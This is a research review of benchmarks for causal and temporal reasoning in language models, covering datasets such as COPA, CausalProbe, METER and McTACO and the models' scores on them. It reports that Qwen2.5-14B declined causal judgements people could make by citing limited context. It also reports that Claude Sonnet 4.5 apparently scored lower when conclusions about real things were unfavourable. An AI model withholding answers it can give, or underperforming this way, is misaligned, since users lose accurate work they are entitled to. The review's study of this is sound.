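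One kind of hint is a word that occurs more often in right answers than in wrong ones. For each word, the researchers took the questions where it appears in only one alternative and calculated how often that alternative was right. The word "a" appeared in only one alternative in 106 of the 500 development questions, and that alternative was right in 57.5% of them. For the word "was", the figure was 61.8% of 55 questions. The word "the" was more common in wrong answers, and the alternative containing it was right in only 38.8% of 85 questions. Each of these hints is weak. Picking the alternative with "a" and guessing on the other 394 questions would score 51.6%, so a model has to combine many such hints to reach 59.6%.

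The researchers then labelled 190 of the test items "easy", because RoBERTa had got them right without the question in all three of its training runs, and the other 310 "hard". They also wrote a second version of the development questions, called Balanced COPA, to make the hints useless. For every original item, they kept both alternatives and wrote a new premise that made the wrong one right. For example, if the man hid his feet, the hole in his sock is the better explanation. Every alternative is now right once and wrong once, so no word in it can predict the answer. People still got 97% of a sample right, though they agreed with each other less often, because the right answer sometimes depends on a single word in the new premise.

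| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best word-count system | 75.3 | 69.0 | 71.4 |
| BERT, trained on COPA | 83.9 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| BERT, trained on Balanced COPA | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, trained on COPA | 91.6 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Balanced COPA | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

BERT clearly used the hints. Most of its lead over the word-count system was on the easy questions, and the gap between its easy and hard scores disappeared when its training data no longer contained hints. Its overall score barely fell, however, so Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues think it can learn something of the real task when it can't rely on hints. The easy questions may also be a little easier even without the hints. The word-count system scored six points higher on them, although it never saw COPA's answers and so couldn't have learned the hints.

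Balanced COPA has twice as many training questions as COPA, which may explain the models' better scores on hard questions. After training on only 500 balanced questions, BERT answered 72.8% of the hard questions correctly and RoBERTa 85.4%, almost the same as after training on COPA.

RoBERTa seems to use the hints too, but to depend on them less than BERT does. The 2019 paper concludes that RoBERTa, unlike BERT, does not appear to rely on them, but its own figures make that doubtful. RoBERTa did six points better on easy questions than on hard ones after ordinary training, and no better on them after balanced training. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021) found much the same in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*. Their RoBERTa got 90.5% of easy questions and 83.9% of hard ones after training on COPA, and 90.0% and 88.1% after training on Balanced COPA.

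### Shuffled answers

Removing the question reveals only the hints within the answers. A model could also match words in an answer with words in the question, much as the word-count systems did. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, tested for this by keeping the question and shuffling the words within each answer. In one item, a host cancels a party. The right answer, that she was certain she had the flu, becomes "She had was she the certain flu", and the wrong answer, that she worried about catching it, becomes "She would she catch the worried flu". RoBERTa averaged 78% on the shuffled answers.

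If a model can work out the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. A score of 78% gives a *k* of 56%, and RoBERTa's 87.7% on intact text gives 75%. So RoBERTa may not need to read the answers in order for about three quarters of the questions it can work out, and word order adds about ten points to its score.

A score of about 78% on ordinary COPA is therefore no evidence that a model follows the sentences it chooses between. This applies to BERT, and to RoBERTa when Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda fine-tuned it on 8 to 64 examples written as prompts, where it scored between 77% and 79% on intact text. The equal scores don't prove that the models ignored word order, because they may have got different questions right. Later models might well do better than RoBERTa on shuffled answers, so 78% is not a fixed amount to subtract from their scores.

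Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda call whatever RoBERTa used here a "superficial cue", which seems too strong. Someone who reads "foot hammer a his dropped he on" can still use real knowledge about hammers to tell how the toe broke. But the test does show that most COPA questions can be answered by knowing which things tend to go together, without working out who did what.

They also reported that RoBERTa, fine-tuned with prompts, correctly answered 82–88% of the questions that most of the shuffled-answer models had solved and only 54–58% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the second group consists of questions that other copies of RoBERTa had got wrong. That group would contain the hardest questions for RoBERTa, whatever made them hard.

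### Questions from later news

COPA has been public since 2011, so contamination is as much a concern as with GLUCOSE. Chi and colleagues built CausalProbe-2024 to rule it out. They downloaded 3,669 articles that the BBC and the *Guardian* published between 1 January and 29 April 2024 and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write questions about them. The four models they tested had training data ending between September 2021 and August 2023, before any of the articles appeared.

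Each question comes with a short summary of the news story. In Chi and colleagues' example, the mayor of Peterborough has admitted using ChatGPT to help write his speeches, and the city council is considering an AI strategy and ethical guidelines. The task is to pick the result of the mayor's use of ChatGPT from four options: greater public engagement, more efficient speechwriting, an AI strategy for the council, and ethical guidelines. The official answer is more efficient speechwriting, which does not appear in the summary.

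There are three versions of the test:

- In the Easy version, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote questions on the model of an existing collection of causal questions.
- In the Hard version, it first listed causes and effects from an article, then made up false ones to serve as wrong options.
- In the multiple-answer version, which GPT-4o mini wrote, between one and four options are right.

The Easy and Hard versions have 3,461 questions each, and all four models did much worse on them than on COPA. These questions have four options, while those in COPA and e-CARE have two, so the figures in brackets below are adjusted for guessing, using the same calculation as for the shuffled answers.

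| Accuracy (%), with the share left after allowing for guesses | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2 (50) | 93.7 (87) | 94.8 (90) | 99.1 (98) |
| e-CARE | 68.4 (37) | 77.8 (56) | 81.4 (63) | 86.1 (72) |
| CausalProbe, Easy | 61.6 (49) | 71.5 (62) | 73.2 (64) | 75.8 (68) |
| CausalProbe, Hard | 56.5 (42) | 65.2 (54) | 67.1 (56) | 69.2 (59) |

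On the multiple-answer version, all the models often missed correct options. When Chi and colleagues penalized wrong choices but not missing ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%, so the models seldom picked a false cause or effect.

Chi and colleagues conclude that models mostly retrieve causal knowledge they learned in training and can't work out new causal relations as people do. They support this with a theoretical argument about next-word prediction. When they added general knowledge and a reminder of the goal to the prompt, scores on CausalProbe rose by at most 2.6 points.

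### Is freshness the reason for the drop?

The publication dates are good evidence that the models had not seen the articles. Chi and colleagues also ran a statistical check, called Min-K% Prob, on the two LLaMA models. It averages the log-probabilities of the tokens a model found least likely, on the assumption that text seen in training contains few very unlikely words. For the least likely 10% of tokens, LLaMA 3 8B had an average negative log-probability of 16.6 on COPA and 9.0 on CausalProbe Easy. Chi and colleagues interpret the lower number as a sign of fresher text, but under the method's assumption it suggests that the model has seen the text before. The difference probably arises because a short COPA sentence comes with no context, while the earlier words of a news summary make the later ones easier to predict. Either way, the check doesn't show that the models had memorised COPA.

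The drop has other possible causes, most obviously the number of options. After the adjustment for guessing, three of the four models do better on CausalProbe Easy than on e-CARE, and Claude 3 Opus does worse. The drop from COPA remains large for every model except LLaMA 2. The adjustment is rough, since a model can often eliminate one or two options before it guesses.

Chi and colleagues also tested the models on CausalNet, a set of 1,000 scenarios that ChatGPT wrote and researchers published in 2024, after the training data of all four models ended. Despite the later date, Claude 3 Opus scored 93.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 89.7%, well above their scores on e-CARE, which is two years older. Chi and colleagues suggest that the scenarios may resemble ChatGPT's training data. If so, what matters is how familiar the subject is, and the date of the questions is only a rough guide to that. The two main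 versions of CausalProbe come from the same articles and are equally recent, yet every model scored five to seven points lower on the Hard version.

No one matched the questions for difficulty either. The full test had no human baseline, but Chi and colleagues ran two small checks on the Hard version. Seventeen volunteers with at least a master's degree answered 20 questions each and averaged 87%. The 13 who did well enough and did not find the task too hard then answered 260 questions, with three people answering each one. For 232 of these questions, at least two of the three chose the official answer. Claude 3 Opus got 73.3% on those 232, only four points more than on the whole Hard version.

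These four models were worse than people at questions about the news. But people were also worse at these questions than at COPA, where the crowd workers' majority answers were perfect. Some of Claude 3 Opus's 30-point drop must therefore come from harder or flawed questions, and we can't tell from this test how much of the rest comes from missing knowledge and how much from poor reasoning.

### Nine million questions about everyday life

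Another way to prevent memorisation is to have too many questions to memorise. For *COLD*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2024) generated 9,520,340 questions about five activities: baking a cake, shopping for groceries, taking a bus, taking a train and planting a tree. They started from a collection of step-by-step descriptions by crowd workers, with about 100 descriptions of each activity. The aligned descriptions gave them a graph of the possible orders of the steps, and they drew a second graph by hand to show which steps cause which.

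A program chose sets of three steps in which two are causally connected and the third is independent of both. The earlier of the connected steps is the cause, the later is the effect, and the third is the wrong answer. If the premise is going out to buy cake mix, the effect is coming home with the ingredients, and the wrong answer is going to the kitchen, which a person can do without having shopped. The graphs produced only 4,392 such sets, and the millions of questions come from different people's wordings of the same steps. A model could therefore do well by learning a modest number of relations, without memorising the questions.

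Joshi and colleagues tested ten small open models on 10,000 questions per activity. Microsoft's phi-2 did best, averaging 80% correct, with scores from 72% for the bus to 85% for the cake. Llama 3 8B averaged 76%. Five graduate students got 92.2% on a sample of 100 questions. Several older models got almost exactly 50%, the score a model would get by always giving the same letter, and gpt-neo-2.7B was never more than 0.01 points away from 50%.

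A model can answer some of these questions from the order of events alone. Asked what caused the cake to bake until ready, it can reject "carefully remove cake from pan" because that happens afterwards. When the researchers wrote a version in which the wrong answer also fits the order of events, scores fell significantly. The main test therefore at least partly measures knowledge of the usual order of steps.

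Joshi and colleagues also tried to get causal judgements out of the models indirectly. They defined the strength of a causal link as

Δ(E₁ → E₂) = P(E₂ | do(E₁)) − P(E₂ | do(not E₁))

where "do" means making an event happen, or preventing it, and not merely observing whether it did. They estimated both terms by describing the steps so far, adding that E₁ did or did not take place, and reading off the probabilities of the model's answers. They then averaged over many possible sequences of earlier steps, so that those steps would not be mistaken for the influence of E₁. Llama 3 8B got 66% this way. That was better than the 57% from its judgements of order without the averaging, but ten points worse than asking it outright.

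### The news questions again, with newer models

In *CausalityCheck*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from the Hard version of CausalProbe. They argue that a model may reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so they had GPT-5 turn each question into three further tasks. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the seven large general-purpose models.

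| Task | Chance (%) | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 25 | 95.1–99.9 |
| Judge whether the text gives enough information to answer it | 50 | 71.7–86.7 |
| Judge whether a chain of causes is right | 50 | 48.6–76.8 |
| Put a conclusion into one of four grades of reliability | 25 | 34.1–45.0 |

The scores on the first task are far above the 69% that Claude 3 Opus got in Chi and colleagues' test. Li, Duo and colleagues suspect that the newer models had the 2024 news in their training data. But they also report that their ten graduate students threw out most of the original questions, often because the right option was disputable, and that only 88 of 300 were kept in the original wording. The near-perfect scores come from the remaining questions, so they are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The removals also suggest that many of CausalProbe's questions had no clear answer.

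Recall of particular news stories can't be the whole explanation either. In one set of variants, GPT-5 replaced a real name with an invented one, such as "synthetica cognita" for artificial intelligence. The seven models still got 95–100% of the questions right.

In the third task, models judged whether chains of events were correct. One item begins with a surge of interest in AI that led to more media coverage. The correct chain continues with criticism for hype and a greater responsibility to report accurately, while the incorrect one continues with more articles and so a better understanding of AI among journalists. Grok 4 judged 76.8% of the chains correctly, but the other six models got between 49% and 59%. The students who checked the items agreed closely about them, so the chains were probably not too vague to judge. A model that approved every chain would also get about 50%, so accuracy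 alone can't show whether the weaker models did this or couldn't tell the chains apart.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results give reason to suspect that low scores can have a cause other than inability. It judged 47–49% of the chains correctly in the original wording, in a paraphrase, and with an irrelevant fact added, but 93% with an invented name. Li, Duo and colleagues got the same result in three runs. From one example about negative coverage of AI, they suggest that the model avoids unfavourable conclusions about real things. That explanation is a guess, but the 93% score shows that the model can follow most of the chains.

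They also take the generally higher scores with invented names as evidence that models otherwise rely on stored knowledge instead of the text. But GPT-5.1 gained nothing from invented names on the first three tasks. It improved only on the reliability grades, from about 35% to 60%, and this was the task on which the students agreed with each other least.

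## Finding causal links in a passage

A model can answer most COPA questions from general knowledge, such as the fact that a falling hammer can break a toe. Other tests give the model a passage and ask which events in it caused which, so that the answer depends on the passage. The most common is event causality identification, in which the model decides whether one of two marked events in a text caused the other.

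Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, give an example from a news report. A food company in Philadelphia suspended a woman from her job. Minutes later she came back with a gun, killed two women and critically injured a third co-worker. The question is whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related. The right answer is yes, although the report contains no word like "because" and the reader has to infer the motive.

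### What annotators count as a cause

Most of this research uses three collections of text in which people marked the causal links. Wang and colleagues, who made the largest collection, give these figures.

| Collection | Texts | Causal links | Average distance between linked events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank (2014) | 183 news articles | 318 | 11 words |
| EventStoryLine (2017) | 258 news articles | 4,584 | 76 words |
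| MAVEN-ERE (2022) | 4,480 Wikipedia articles | 57,992 | 92 words |

Judging every possible pair of events in a long article takes too long, so the makers of the two larger collections found ways to reduce the work. Annotators of EventStoryLine took one event at a time and picked out its causes from all the events that came before it. *EventFull* (2024), a later annotation project, adopted this procedure after trials in which it was faster than judging each pair separately and gave better labels.

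MAVEN-ERE annotators could skip any causal link that followed from two others. If A caused B and B caused C, software added the link from A to C afterwards. This can give odd results. If Omar's nap led to a burnt loaf, the loaf set off the alarm, and the alarm woke him, the rule implies that falling asleep caused him to wake up. EventStoryLine has no such rule, so a remote cause may count in one dataset but not the other.

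A score on any of these collections measures agreement with the annotators, so it matters how well they agreed with each other. Two annotators of Causal-TimeBank worked separately on five documents. According to *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016), their causal links had an overlap of 0.73 on the Dice coefficient, which equals the F1 that one annotator would get if the other's links were the right answers. For MAVEN-ERE, Wang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

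κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of pairs but would agree on 70% by chance, because both usually answer "no link", kappa is 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.67. Kappa for MAVEN-ERE was 0.695. Its final labels come from a majority vote of three people, which is more reliable than any one annotator, so a model could reasonably score somewhat higher than these figures. A near-perfect score would suggest that the model had also learned the annotators' habits.

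Annotators also miss links. The Causal-TimeBank annotators noticed gaps in their list of events as they worked, and adding 137 events raised the number of links by about 56%. As in Sun and colleagues' version of GLUCOSE, a model loses points for finding a real cause that nobody annotated.

### Models that say yes too often

In spring 2023, Gao and colleagues asked four OpenAI models yes-or-no questions about pairs of events, without giving them examples, and compared them with small models they had fine-tuned. The table shows how often three of the systems were right about linked pairs and about unlinked pairs.

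| Accuracy (%), linked / unlinked pairs | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.7 / 41.4 | 97.4 / 39.1 | 92.4 / 33.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.2 / 54.4 | 82.6 / 55.0 | 85.8 / 28.5 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 63.8 / 82.8 | 62.3 / 86.4 | 76.6 / 87.1 |

GPT-4 found nearly every link, but it also reported a link for 59% to 66% of the unlinked pairs. Gao and colleagues call this "causal hallucination", and their result is the clearest early measurement of over-attribution of cause. GPT-4's F1 on EventStoryLine was 42.2%, compared with 50.8% for the fine-tuned RoBERTa and about 30% for answering yes every time. Its F1 on Causal-TimeBank was only 11.5%, mostly because linked pairs are rarer there. They make up about 4% of the pairs, compared with about 18% in EventStoryLine, so a similar rate of false alarms lowers F1 much more.

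Some of the false alarms may be correct answers. *ClimateCause* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda et al., 2026) lists Causal-TimeBank among the datasets that leave out implicit causes, so a model that correctly infers an unstated cause there is marked wrong. But GPT-4 had its highest rate of false alarms on MAVEN-ERE, where annotators marked far more links, so missing labels are unlikely to explain all the false alarms.

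Two-choice tests hide a model's tendency to accept false causal links. GPT-4 picked the right alternative in 98.1% of COPA questions, but when Gao and colleagues asked about each alternative separately, it accepted 97.9% of the right ones and 61.5% of the wrong ones. COPA's wrong alternatives only have to be less plausible than the right ones, so accepting some of them is defensible.

Gao and colleagues suggest that models over-attribute causation because they are trained on ordinary text, in which people often write that one event led to another but hardly ever write that two events were unrelated. The researchers did not test this directly.

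The other possible cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. Over three successive OpenAI models, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, accuracy on EventStoryLine's unlinked pairs fell from 67.7% to 54.4% to 41.4%. When Gao and colleagues applied RLHF to an open model, FLAN-T5, its accuracy on those pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. But accuracy rose from 43.1% to 67.7% when OpenAI applied RLHF to text-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-003, so RLHF can apparently raise or lower accuracy on these pairs.

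Rewording the question changed how often a model answered yes more than how well it distinguished linked from unlinked pairs. With the original wording, text-davinci-003 was right about 74.4% of linked pairs and 67.7% of unlinked pairs. Asking for "one-step" causes changed these to 44.4% and 91.7%, and asking whether one event would "lead to" the other changed them to 88.3% and 46.5%. Across eight wordings, the average of the two accuracies stayed between 65% and 73%. With a ninth wording, a counterfactual question, the model answered yes for 99% of the unlinked pairs. Adding solved examples to the prompt often made results worse too. With two linked and four unlinked examples, accuracy on unlinked pairs fell to 18.2%.

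### Models that say no too often

Other models have the opposite fault. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, selected equal numbers of causally linked and unlinked event pairs from EventStoryLine. They then varied, one at a time, the length of the text, the number of events and the distance between the two events. The table shows accuracy on linked pairs minus accuracy on unlinked pairs, in percentage points, for texts of different lengths. A positive number means the model infers causal links too often, and a negative number means it infers them too rarely.

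| | Under 300 words | 300–600 words | 600–1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.2 | +20.3 | +46.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −41.5 | −5.7 | +8.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −26.5 | +13.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −49.3 | −23.2 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output | +35.6 | +41.8 | +44.7 |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B leaned towards "no" in all nine conditions of the experiment. It often replied that the context was limited and needed confirmation, although people could judge the same cases from the same text. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B leaned towards "yes" in six of the nine conditions, so Zhao, Yan and Hu are too broad in describing the leaning towards "no" as a trait of the Qwen series.

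Zhao, Li and colleagues attribute the refusals to a lack of causal knowledge. Zhao, Yan and Hu suspect that training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning, made the model cautious. The last row of the table supports the second explanation. The two 14B models began with the same pretraining, and further training on text from DeepSeek-R1, which itself over-attributes causation, reversed the bias. This is also evidence against the idea that ordinary text alone makes models over-attribute causation.

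Zhao, Li and colleagues reduced the bias by splitting the question in two: whether the earlier event made the later one happen, and whether the later one would still have happened without it, with everything the earlier event did not affect held fixed. They took five answers to each question from GPT-3.5 Turbo and five from Qwen2.5-14B, and counted a pair as causal if the later event came out more likely with the earlier one than without it. In the text-length test, the average gap fell to 11.6 points, from 23.8 and 28.3 for the two models separately, and accuracy rose to 72.5%, from 68.3% and 69.3%. A majority vote between the two models reached 69.1% accuracy with a gap of 28.7 points, so the gain did not come just from combining models with opposite faults.

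These are mostly small or old models by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. *SERE* (2026) still describes over-attribution as a clear weakness of prompted models, but cites the 2023 results for it. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, found it especially severe in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Fine-tuning those models on step-by-step answers greatly reduced over-attribution and raised their average accuracy.

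### Grading the strength of a cause

People seldom think of causes as all or nothing, so Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023) built *CRAB* to test degrees of causation. They collected 173 articles on 20 news stories, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, and had GPT-3 extract the main events. For each of 2,730 pairs of events, seven crowd workers scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the earlier event caused the later one. They averaged each pair's scores and divided the averages into four grades: no causality (below 20), low (20–50), medium (50–80) and high (above 80).

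They put the question to models in three ways. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| | Yes or no | Choose one of four grades | Give a score, converted to a grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-Alpaca | 60.1 | 11.0 | 21.6 |
| GPT-3 | 57.2 | 35.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 45.6 | 54.7 |

Part of the drop comes from having more possible answers. Random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 50 with two answers and about 25 with four. GPT-4 covers nearly half the distance from guessing to perfection on the yes-or-no questions and about 40% of it when it chooses among four scores. Another part of the drop comes from a milder form of over-attribution, in which the models tended to rate medium causes as high and unrelated events as medium causes.

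The graded labels are also less reliable than yes-or-no labels. Romanou and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 among the crowd workers. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, but it can handle many annotators. Three experts then reviewed the most doubtful quarter of the pairs and reached 0.70, but they had seen the crowd's average and only chose between neighbouring grades. When people disagree this much about whether a cause is medium or high, a model can't score very well, however good its judgement is.

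On the yes-or-no questions, all three models did better when both events came from the same article. GPT-4 scored 80.0 for such pairs and 72.6 for pairs from different articles. Romanou and colleagues think this is because a single article often states the connection outright. When the models had to grade the cause, the advantage was less consistent, and GPT-3 did worse on pairs from the same article. According to Zhao, Yan and Hu, later models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic still do far worse on CRAB's grades than on short two-choice questions.

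### Finding, predicting and imagining

In *The Book of Why* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie arrange causal questions on three levels: association (what goes with what), intervention (what would happen if someone did X) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if X had been different). *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this scheme to texts. Its first level is finding a cause in a passage, which already requires more than association.

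METER has 4,145 passages, each with one question on each of three levels of causal reasoning. One passage describes a heart patient with a blocked artery that went untreated for four hours. The first question asks what caused the poor blood supply to the heart, the second what would happen if doctors performed the standard procedure for opening the artery, and the third whether less heart muscle would have died if someone had found the blockage at the first screening. Earlier tests usually covered one level or used different texts for different levels. Because METER uses the same passages for all three, differences in scores between levels can't come from the passages.

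Li, Huang and colleagues built the test in four steps.

1. They took pairs of cause and effect from EventStoryLine, MAVEN-ERE and two other collections, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro expand the marked words into full descriptions.
2. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and a large Qwen3 model about each pair without the passage, and kept only pairs for which all three answered that there was no causal link. This stops a model from doing well by recalling what usually causes what.
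3. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and four wrong options for each. It also wrote the right answers on the second and third levels, while those on the first level come from the original annotations.
4. Nine students edited the questions and threw out bad ones. Their agreement on the checks, measured with a form of kappa for several annotators, was between 0.71 and 0.78.

The table shows accuracy without solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would give 20%.

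| Accuracy (%) | Finding a cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 81.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9 | 78.0 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.3 | 71.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0 | 53.5 | 43.3 |
| Five students, 100 passages | 95.8 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The strongest models were nearly as good as the students at finding a cause and about 18 points behind on the counterfactual questions. Above 4 billion parameters, size made almost no difference to finding a cause, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 18 points higher than the 4-billion one on each of the other two levels. Solved examples helped a little, and raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score to 77.5%.

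Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the test, which could have favoured models from the same family, but GPT-5 did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro. The quality of the items is a bigger worry. One passage says that Aimery of Cyprus may have taken the title of king around April or May 1196, "because" the pope addressed him as king in a letter that December. The letter is the historian's evidence, but the official answer gives it as the reason Aimery took the title, even though it was written seven months later. Step 2 probably lets in mislabelled pairs like this one, because three strong models will usually agree that there's no link, and the students have to catch them.

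Many answers on the higher levels are also speculative. The intervention question about the same passage asks what would happen if the pope made the new Catholic clergy share their income with the Greek Orthodox bishops. The official answer is that the clergy would use the payments to press the bishops into accepting their authority, and one wrong option is that the local population would revolt. Neither appears in the passage. The students scored above 90%, which suggests that most questions have a recognisable best answer, but the models' scores may decline partly because they guess differently about what would follow.

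### Which wrong answers models choose, and why

Each wrong option in METER belongs to one of four types, so a model's wrong answers can show what kind of error it made. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Share of errors (%) | Finding a cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant fact: true in the passage but not a cause | 45.6 | 21.4 | 16.5 |
| Unfounded: not in the passage | 28.9 | 45.9 | 50.5 |
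| Contradicts the passage or the question | 12.0 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 13.6 | 14.6 | 6.7 |

On questions about causes, the model's most common error was choosing another fact from the passage. On the higher levels, its errors were mostly options with no basis in the text, and Li, Huang and colleagues conclude that models become less faithful to the passage at those levels. Another possible explanation is that the official answers are speculative and also go beyond the passage, which makes such wrong options look much like the right ones.

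Li, Huang and colleagues also examined the attention weights of three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. These weights are numbers that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The researchers multiplied each weight by how much a small change in it would affect the model's error, then added up the sizes of these products across the parts of a layer. A high total for a pair of tokens means that information passing from one to the other matters for the answer.

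People marked the evidence sentences in 500 test items. The average flow from these sentences to the option Qwen3-4B chose was 0.169 when it identified the cause correctly and 0.125 when it did not. The flow from irrelevant parts of the passage was higher for wrong answers (0.126) than for right ones (0.095). On the other two levels, the flow from the evidence was low (0.09 to 0.12) for both right and wrong answers.

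They then blocked information from flowing directly from the evidence to the options in the first 24 layers of Qwen3-4B. The model's accuracy at finding a cause fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, but its accuracy on the other levels barely changed, staying at about 53% for intervention. This result is stronger evidence than the flow scores because it shows the effect of removing the connection. The model was evidently answering intervention questions from something other than the marked evidence, perhaps general knowledge or the wording of the options. However, information from the marked evidence can still reach the answer through other tokens.

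Repeating the evidence in the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.6 points, and the models then confused cause and effect more often. Failing to find the right sentence therefore seems to be a small part of the problem, at least in models of this size.

### Direct causes in a pile of news reports

METER's passages average about 230 tokens. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with much longer material, averaging about 20 articles and 28,000 tokens for each of 60 news topics. Some of the articles are included only to mislead. Each of the competition's 2,831 questions gives an event and four options, from which a system has to choose the direct causes. For a severe flood, heavy rain is a direct cause, while global warming is only background.

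More than one option can be right, as in about 44% of the training and development questions. A system gets one point for choosing exactly the right set, half a point for choosing only some of the right options and no wrong ones, and nothing if it chooses any wrong option. A system that always chose exactly one correct cause would therefore score about 0.78. The three best teams scored 0.95, 0.91 and 0.90. In an earlier pilot test with 200 questions, GPT-4 got 69% with the full articles and 70% with summaries.

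The winning team's system searched for the relevant evidence, had a language model reason about it, and then corrected inconsistent answers. Another team just fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, shuffling the order of the options, and scored 0.88. Many teams made their systems cautious, because a single false cause lost them all credit for the question. Developers can evidently train or engineer away over-attribution when it is penalized in the scoring.

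Three annotators labelled the candidate causes as strong, moderate or not causal, and their agreement was only 0.51 (alpha). The top scores are higher than this agreement would suggest because the questions are easier than the raw judgements. Cao and colleagues removed pairs on which all three annotators disagreed, and some wrong options describe events that happened after the target. Systems could also learn from the 1,819 training questions how the annotators distinguished direct causes from background.

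### Causes that the text leaves unstated

Gao and colleagues (2023) found that OpenAI models are better at identifying a cause when a word like "therefore" marks it. Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) studied a harder version of the problem in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* They took 292 academic papers that contain a diagram of causes and effects, removed the diagram, and asked models to reconstruct it from the text, telling them how many variables to find. The diagrams have 25 variables and 37 arrows on average.

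Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with an average F1 of 0.535, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.510 and Gemini 3 Pro with 0.501. Every model's F1 was about half as high on the least explicit papers as on the most explicit. A paper counts as more explicit when its text mentions a larger share of the diagram's variables, directly or indirectly, whether or not it states the links between them. Part of the drop is unavoidable because no reader could reliably name a variable that isn't in the text.

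Even when Saklad and colleagues gave the models the names of all the variables, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.551. But 85–90% of the models' arrows had some support in the text, while only 17–33% matched an arrow in the original diagram. Many of the apparent errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the text that are missing from the original diagrams.

People also have difficulty with unstated causes. Two experts working for Allein and colleagues independently annotated 11 statements from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They agreed perfectly on which statements contained a causal relation, though almost all of them (ten of eleven) did. Their agreement on which words signalled the relation was slightly worse than chance (kappa = −0.075). Often only one expert noticed an implicit cause, such as the human activity in "anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions",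 and the other usually accepted it after an explanation. A model's low score on implicit causes may therefore be due as much to causes missing from the answer key as to the model's poor understanding.

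## Answering questions about order and duration

Experts often disagree about whether a text implies a cause. They seem to agree more easily on whether one event started before another, so questions about time can have clearer right answers. Most of the evidence on how language models answer them comes from four datasets.

### The question sets

*"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduces McTACO, a dataset that tests everyday knowledge about time. Crowd workers wrote its 1,893 questions about single sentences. The questions concern how long an event lasts, how often it happens, when it usually happens, what comes before or after it, and whether a state is permanent. In one item, the chairman of the company Ratners says that a deal still benefits the firm, and the question is how long he spoke. The right answers are "30 minutes"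 and "1 hour", and the wrong ones are "9 hours" and "twenty seconds". BERT accepted "9 hours" as readily as "1 hour".

McTACO questions have an average of about seven candidate answers, and under the strict score, a model gets a question right only if it judges every candidate correctly. Someone who judges about 96% of individual answers correctly would get all seven right only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). One expert who answered 100 questions scored 75.8%, and BERT scored 42.7%. A model could score higher than the expert, because four crowd workers had to agree on each label and any one person will sometimes differ from them.

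CaTeRS, the 320 annotated stories from 2016, is also used to test event ordering. The model gets a story's events in scrambled order and has to put them in the order they happened. One story includes the events "Tim drank a little too much" and "His golf game was awful", which can be ordered by recognizing that the drinking explains the bad golf. Models are usually scored by the share of event pairs they put in the right order.

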